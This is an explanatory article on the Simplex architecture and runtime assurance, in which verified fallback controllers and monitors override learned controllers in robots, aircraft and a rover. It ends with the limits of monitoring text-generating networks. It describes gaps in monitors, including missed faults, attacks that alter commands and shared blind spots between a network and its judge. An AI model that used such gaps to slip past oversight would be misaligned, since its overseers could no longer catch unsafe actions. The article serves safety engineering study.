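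Abdi and colleagues designed a cheaper version that needs only one processor and recovers by restarting it. In every cycle, the simple controller runs first and puts a safe command in the queue for the motors. The complex controller runs next, and the decision module runs last, replacing the safe command with the complex controller's command only if that command is acceptable. If the complex controller or the decision module produces nothing, the safe command is still in the queue.

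A hardware timer called a watchdog guards against the simple controller itself failing to run. It restarts the computer unless the software regularly confirms that it is working. After a restart, the computer reloads all its software from read-only memory and reruns any unfinished safety tasks. The restart must be fast enough for those tasks to meet their deadlines. A controller that must send a command 50 times a second, like the one Mohan and colleagues used for their pendulum, would have only 20 milliseconds to restart and catch up. Abdi Taghi Abad designed a controller that needs only one new command after each restart, and tested it by injecting faults into a pendulum and a small laboratory helicopter.

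The single-processor design assumes that a fault can stop the simple core from sending commands but can't make it send wrong ones. That is reasonable for a crash but not for an attack, since someone who has taken over the computer can change the commands. For attacks, Abdi Taghi Abad proposes running trusted safety checks at intervals so short that an attacker can't damage the machine between them. The computer can restart from a clean copy of its software before each check, or run the check in a protected part of the processor.

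Physical damage is harder to deal with, because it can make a correct program wrong for the machine it controls. If worn brakes increased the dot's stopping distance from 3.5 to 6 metres, the decision module would still hand over control at 46 metres, the point its designers had proved safe for the original distance, and the dot would hit the wall. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a damaged wheel on the pendulum's cart increases friction and may make the old recovery region invalid.

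The RSimplex design adds a monitor that estimates how far the machine's behaviour has departed from the model. The simple controller, which also compensates for the damage, takes over if the difference becomes too large or if the state is about to leave the recovery region. In 5,000 simulated flights with a physical failure, the monitor detected the failure within 0.2 seconds 99.9% of the time. It missed a failure that made the disturbance fluctuate too fast for its filter, and it didn't react when the complex controller began issuing random commands. In both cases, the system has to rely on switching when the state nears the limit of the recovery region.

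RSimplex can handle only damage whose effects have known limits, and it assumes the sensors and motors still work. The single-processor design also assumes correct sensor readings. Crenshaw notes that the early pendulum could not have stayed up with a faulty sensor, because the decision module would have had the wrong state for the pendulum. Engineers can reduce this risk by adding sensors. The 777 has three radio altimeters, and according to Bartley its flight computers use the middle reading, so a single wrong altitude has no effect. If one altimeter has failed and the other two disagree, the computers discard both readings.

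## Does the argument hold when the complex component is learned?

Sha's guarantee doesn't depend on how the complex component works, so the same reasoning applies if it is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training rather than rules a programmer wrote. A network may need the safeguard more than ordinary software. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* that most methods for proving things about neural networks could not handle models as large as those in real use, which may contain millions or billions of these numbers.

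Developers also retrain networks often, and each retraining is an upgrade like the ones Simplex was designed for. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) note that a more complex main controller doesn't make the safeguard harder to verify, and that engineers don't have to verify the safeguard again when they change the controller. They add that engineers should still have some confidence in the main controller.

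### From Simplex to runtime assurance

Simplex is a form of runtime assurance, the practice of monitoring an unverified controller in operation and overriding it when safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues open with an example in which the unverified controller is a person. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system predicts the path of this recovery manoeuvre and starts it when the path is about to meet the terrain, so it would have worked the same way with a neural network flying.

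In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published a standard, based on Simplex, for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. A second version in 2021 allowed other designs. Researchers also use runtime assurance while training controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In that setting they often call it a shield.

### A delivery robot, a pendulum and a rover

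In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues simulated a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path because the pavement was 2 metres wide. They trained a controller by reinforcement learning on driving data from three conventional controllers. They also stopped one training run early to get a bad controller. The fallback controller steers towards a point on the path 1 metre ahead and never exceeds 0.5 metres per second.

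They simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths, nearly 1.2 million runs, to find the recovery region. The decision module switches to the fallback when the robot's distance from the path and angle to it reach the edge of this region. The fallback then stays in control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest it had needed to settle. These are the results of 30 runs per controller on a 70-metre track with square corners.

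| Controller | Greatest distance from path | Average speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned, fully trained | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Learned, fully trained, with Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Learned, training stopped early | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Learned, training stopped early, with Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Regulated Pure Pursuit, a conventional controller | 0.734 m | 0.949 m/s |

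Simplex kept the robot within the 1-metre limit even with the bad controller. But the robot strayed by up to 0.936 metres, while the simulations had predicted a maximum of 0.681. Jäger and colleagues blame sharp turns that the simulations hadn't covered. The robot stayed within the limit because there was margin to spare, and a tighter limit would have exposed the gap in the analysis.

The table also shows little reason to use the learned controller on this track. Combined with Simplex, it was about as slow as the fallback alone and strayed further, while the conventional controller was nearly twice as fast and also stayed within the limit. On a gently curved track, the fully trained controller was about 9% faster than the fallback and hardly ever needed it, but the conventional controller was again much faster than both.

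Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, worked with two physical systems. In each, one chip ran two isolated virtual machines, one for the network and the other for the simple controller and monitor. The first system was an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm. Its network had only 769 adjustable numbers, and its monitor used an ellipsoid like those that describe recovery regions in ordinary Simplex systems. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network began to lose control, and the simple controller took over and steadied it. The monitor also checked that the network's commands arrived on time. The slowest took 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond cycle.

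The guarantee needs the monitor to predict the next state, but this system's monitor checked only the current one because the computer had little time to spare. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the pendulum never got into a state it couldn't recover from. Their result is good evidence about their pendulum, but it is a weaker claim than Sha's.

The second machine was a rover that drove itself along a 20-metre course through corridors. As obstacles came closer, the safeguard limited the rover's speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it until a person approved a restart. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safeguard triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 metres per second. The safeguard cut the speed near the walls, and the rover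 finished the course.

The researchers didn't repeat these runs without the monitor, so nobody can say how many crashes it prevented. The rover's core also wasn't very simple, because it ran on a reduced version of Linux with ROS2, a large collection of robot software that sometimes behaved in ways the researchers hadn't expected.

### Sha's work on controllers that keep learning

The networks in these experiments had finished training before they drove anything. No simulator matches reality exactly, so Sha and several colleagues took on the harder case of a controller that keeps learning in the real machine. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) call the learned controller the student and the simple one the teacher. When the machine nears the edge of its safe region, the teacher takes over for a fixed number of steps. The teacher's commands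 also replace the student's in the student's training data, so the student learns how to recover from the unsafe situations it causes. The machine should stay safe throughout training, even if the student never learns to perform well.

They first tested this on a simulated pole balanced on a cart, with friction outside the range the student had trained on. After two rounds of further learning, the student with a teacher stayed inside the safe region. A student that learned without a teacher and one that had stopped learning both left it. The design also kept a real four-legged robot within its limits from the first 15-second run. After 20 runs, or five minutes, the researchers switched the teacher off, and the student stayed safe without it.

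In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) started with an untrained student. They trained it on more of the teacher's rescues whenever the machine was close to danger, because such moments are rare in ordinary training data. They compared six systems on a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross rough ground with patches of ice.

| System | Outcome | Time | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two learned controllers without a fallback | One fell, one collided | – | – |
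| Earlier runtime assurance design | Fell | – | – |
| Neural Simplex, another earlier design | Collided | – | – |
| Teacher alone | Finished | 55.5 s | 26,818 J |
| Student and teacher | Finished | 45.3 s | 21,742 J |

The robot took about 18% less time and used 19% less energy with the student than with the teacher alone. This is better evidence for keeping a learned component than the delivery robot gives. Mao and colleagues argue that the earlier designs rely on a fallback that engineers assume to be safe, which is a problem when the ground differs greatly from the fallback's model. However, they list only one outcome for each system, so we can't tell how often each would fail.

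Their teacher handles ice by recalculating its model and settings from the latest measurements whenever it takes over. That makes the core harder to verify, because it has to solve an optimisation problem while the robot is moving. Cao and colleagues found that one solver gave more reliable solutions, but used another in their real-time experiments because exchanging data with the first would have caused delays. The safety proof also assumes that the teacher's model is wrong by no more than a known amount. Mao and colleagues admit that this assumption can't always hold in conditions such as snow squalls, and add a monitor that estimates the error and compensates for it, much as RSimplex does for physical damage.

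### When the safeguard intervenes too often

The hard part of building a decision module is making it intervene only when necessary, since one that never lets the learned controller act is easy to build and safe. In the delivery robot, each intervention lasted at least 12.45 seconds, during which the fallback could drive up to 6.2 metres. The straight sections of the track were 7.5 or 10 metres long, so an intervention at one corner could last most of the way to the next.

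Unnecessary interventions can also make people less safe. During the development of the F-16's system, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. Hobbs and colleagues describe how its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers decided from the results that an intervention was acceptable if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

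One way to reduce false alarms is reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a system could enter. Musau and colleagues used it on a one-tenth-scale model racing car with several controllers, including a neural network that steered from camera images. The decision module calculated the area the car could reach in the next second if it followed the controller's command. If that area overlapped an obstacle or the area a rival car could occupy, the simple controller took over.

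The module covers the area with rectangles, which always take in a little too much, so they may touch an obstacle that the car would miss. The module then halves the time step and repeats the calculation with twice as many rectangles, each smaller, for as long as another round fits into its 25 milliseconds. If the model is right, a finer calculation can remove false alarms without letting a dangerous command through. But the model assumes that rivals keep their speed and direction for the next second. A rival that swerves could break the guarantee, and allowing for every possible swerve would bring back many of the false alarms.

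### Switching back and forth

Switching repeatedly between two controllers can make a machine unstable, even if each controller keeps it stable on its own. Abrupt switching can also wear out motors and alarm passengers. The delivery robot prevents rapid switching by staying under the fallback for a minimum time. The pendulum uses two thresholds. The simple controller takes over when the ellipsoid function V reaches 1 and gives control back only when V has fallen below 0.1. Both methods keep the learned controller out for longer.

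Hobbs and colleagues describe a gentler alternative called active set invariance filtering, which changes the learned controller's command as little as possible:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖², choosing u only from commands that keep the machine in its safe region

Here u_des is the command the learned controller outputs and u is the command the motors receive. If the network commands 2 metres per second and the fastest safe speed is 1.5, the motors get 1.5. The rover's speed limits work similarly, using fixed zones. The filter gives smoother control than a switch, but it needs more computing power and a more detailed model of the machine, so engineers have more to verify in the core.

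### What the monitor can see

A decision module can only be as reliable as the information it receives. Many autonomous vehicles use neural networks to recognise objects in camera images. If the decision module used the same results as the controller and the network missed a pedestrian, both would act on the same error. The racing car's decision module has this weakness, because its designers assumed it would have the position and speed of every rival.

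Nesti and colleagues kept learned perception out of the rover's core. Only the network's side of the system could use the camera, which looked for a QR code marking the end of the course. The monitor relied on LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances directly. Ordinary software reduced up to 300,000 points per scan to three distances, one ahead and one on each side. Those distances are enough to prevent collisions in a corridor, but a rule about stopping at red lights would also need the light's colour, which LiDAR doesn't detect.

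### When stopping is not safe

The rover could stop, but an aeroplane can't stop in flight. Hobbs and colleagues suggest other safe states for such machines. A fixed-wing aircraft can circle in clear airspace, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that never comes too close to its neighbour. Before accepting a command, the decision module checks that the machine could still reach one of these states afterwards.

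In this approach, even the fallback can be a neural network. It proposes a path to a safe state, and a verified program checks the path before the machine relies on it. If the network later fails to find a new path, the machine follows the last one that passed the check. As in Sha's sorting example, a reliable check makes it unnecessary to trust the program that did the work. The old path is safe only if conditions match the predictions, so a moving obstacle can still make it dangerous.

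Safety rules can conflict. For example, an aircraft might be able to avoid hitting the ground only by entering a no-fly zone. One experimental system deals with the most critical danger first, so it would pull up and enter the zone. If a task has no safe state within reach, the recovery region is empty and Simplex can't help.

### Properties that no simple check captures

All these designs need a critical property that a program can calculate. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must stay at least 30 metres apart:

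√((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²) − 30 ≥ 0

Here x and y are the aircraft's positions. As with Crenshaw's dot, a safe distance now isn't enough if the aircraft are closing too fast, but the decision module can use a stricter rule derived from physics.

When engineers can't check the property they care about, they can sometimes check a substitute. No program can determine whether a dose of morphine will harm a particular patient, but a pump can enforce a limit on the dose. The substitute works because most of the danger comes from one quantity that the pump can measure.

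No simple measurement shows whether a text is truthful or harmless. A program can check that a quotation matches its source letter for letter, but the source may be wrong. A filter for forbidden words would be easy to verify, but it could block a warning about poison and let through a politely worded lie. Whether a text does harm also depends on who reads it and what they do next.

A system can fall back on withholding its answer, although silence may also do harm if someone needs urgent advice. It still lacks a simple module to decide when to fall back. Developers could train a second network to judge the first one's answers, and it might catch many mistakes. But an unverified component would then make the critical decision, and two networks trained on similar material could miss the same errors. This would be closer to N-version programming than to Simplex, since safety would depend on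 the two networks rarely being wrong about the same text.
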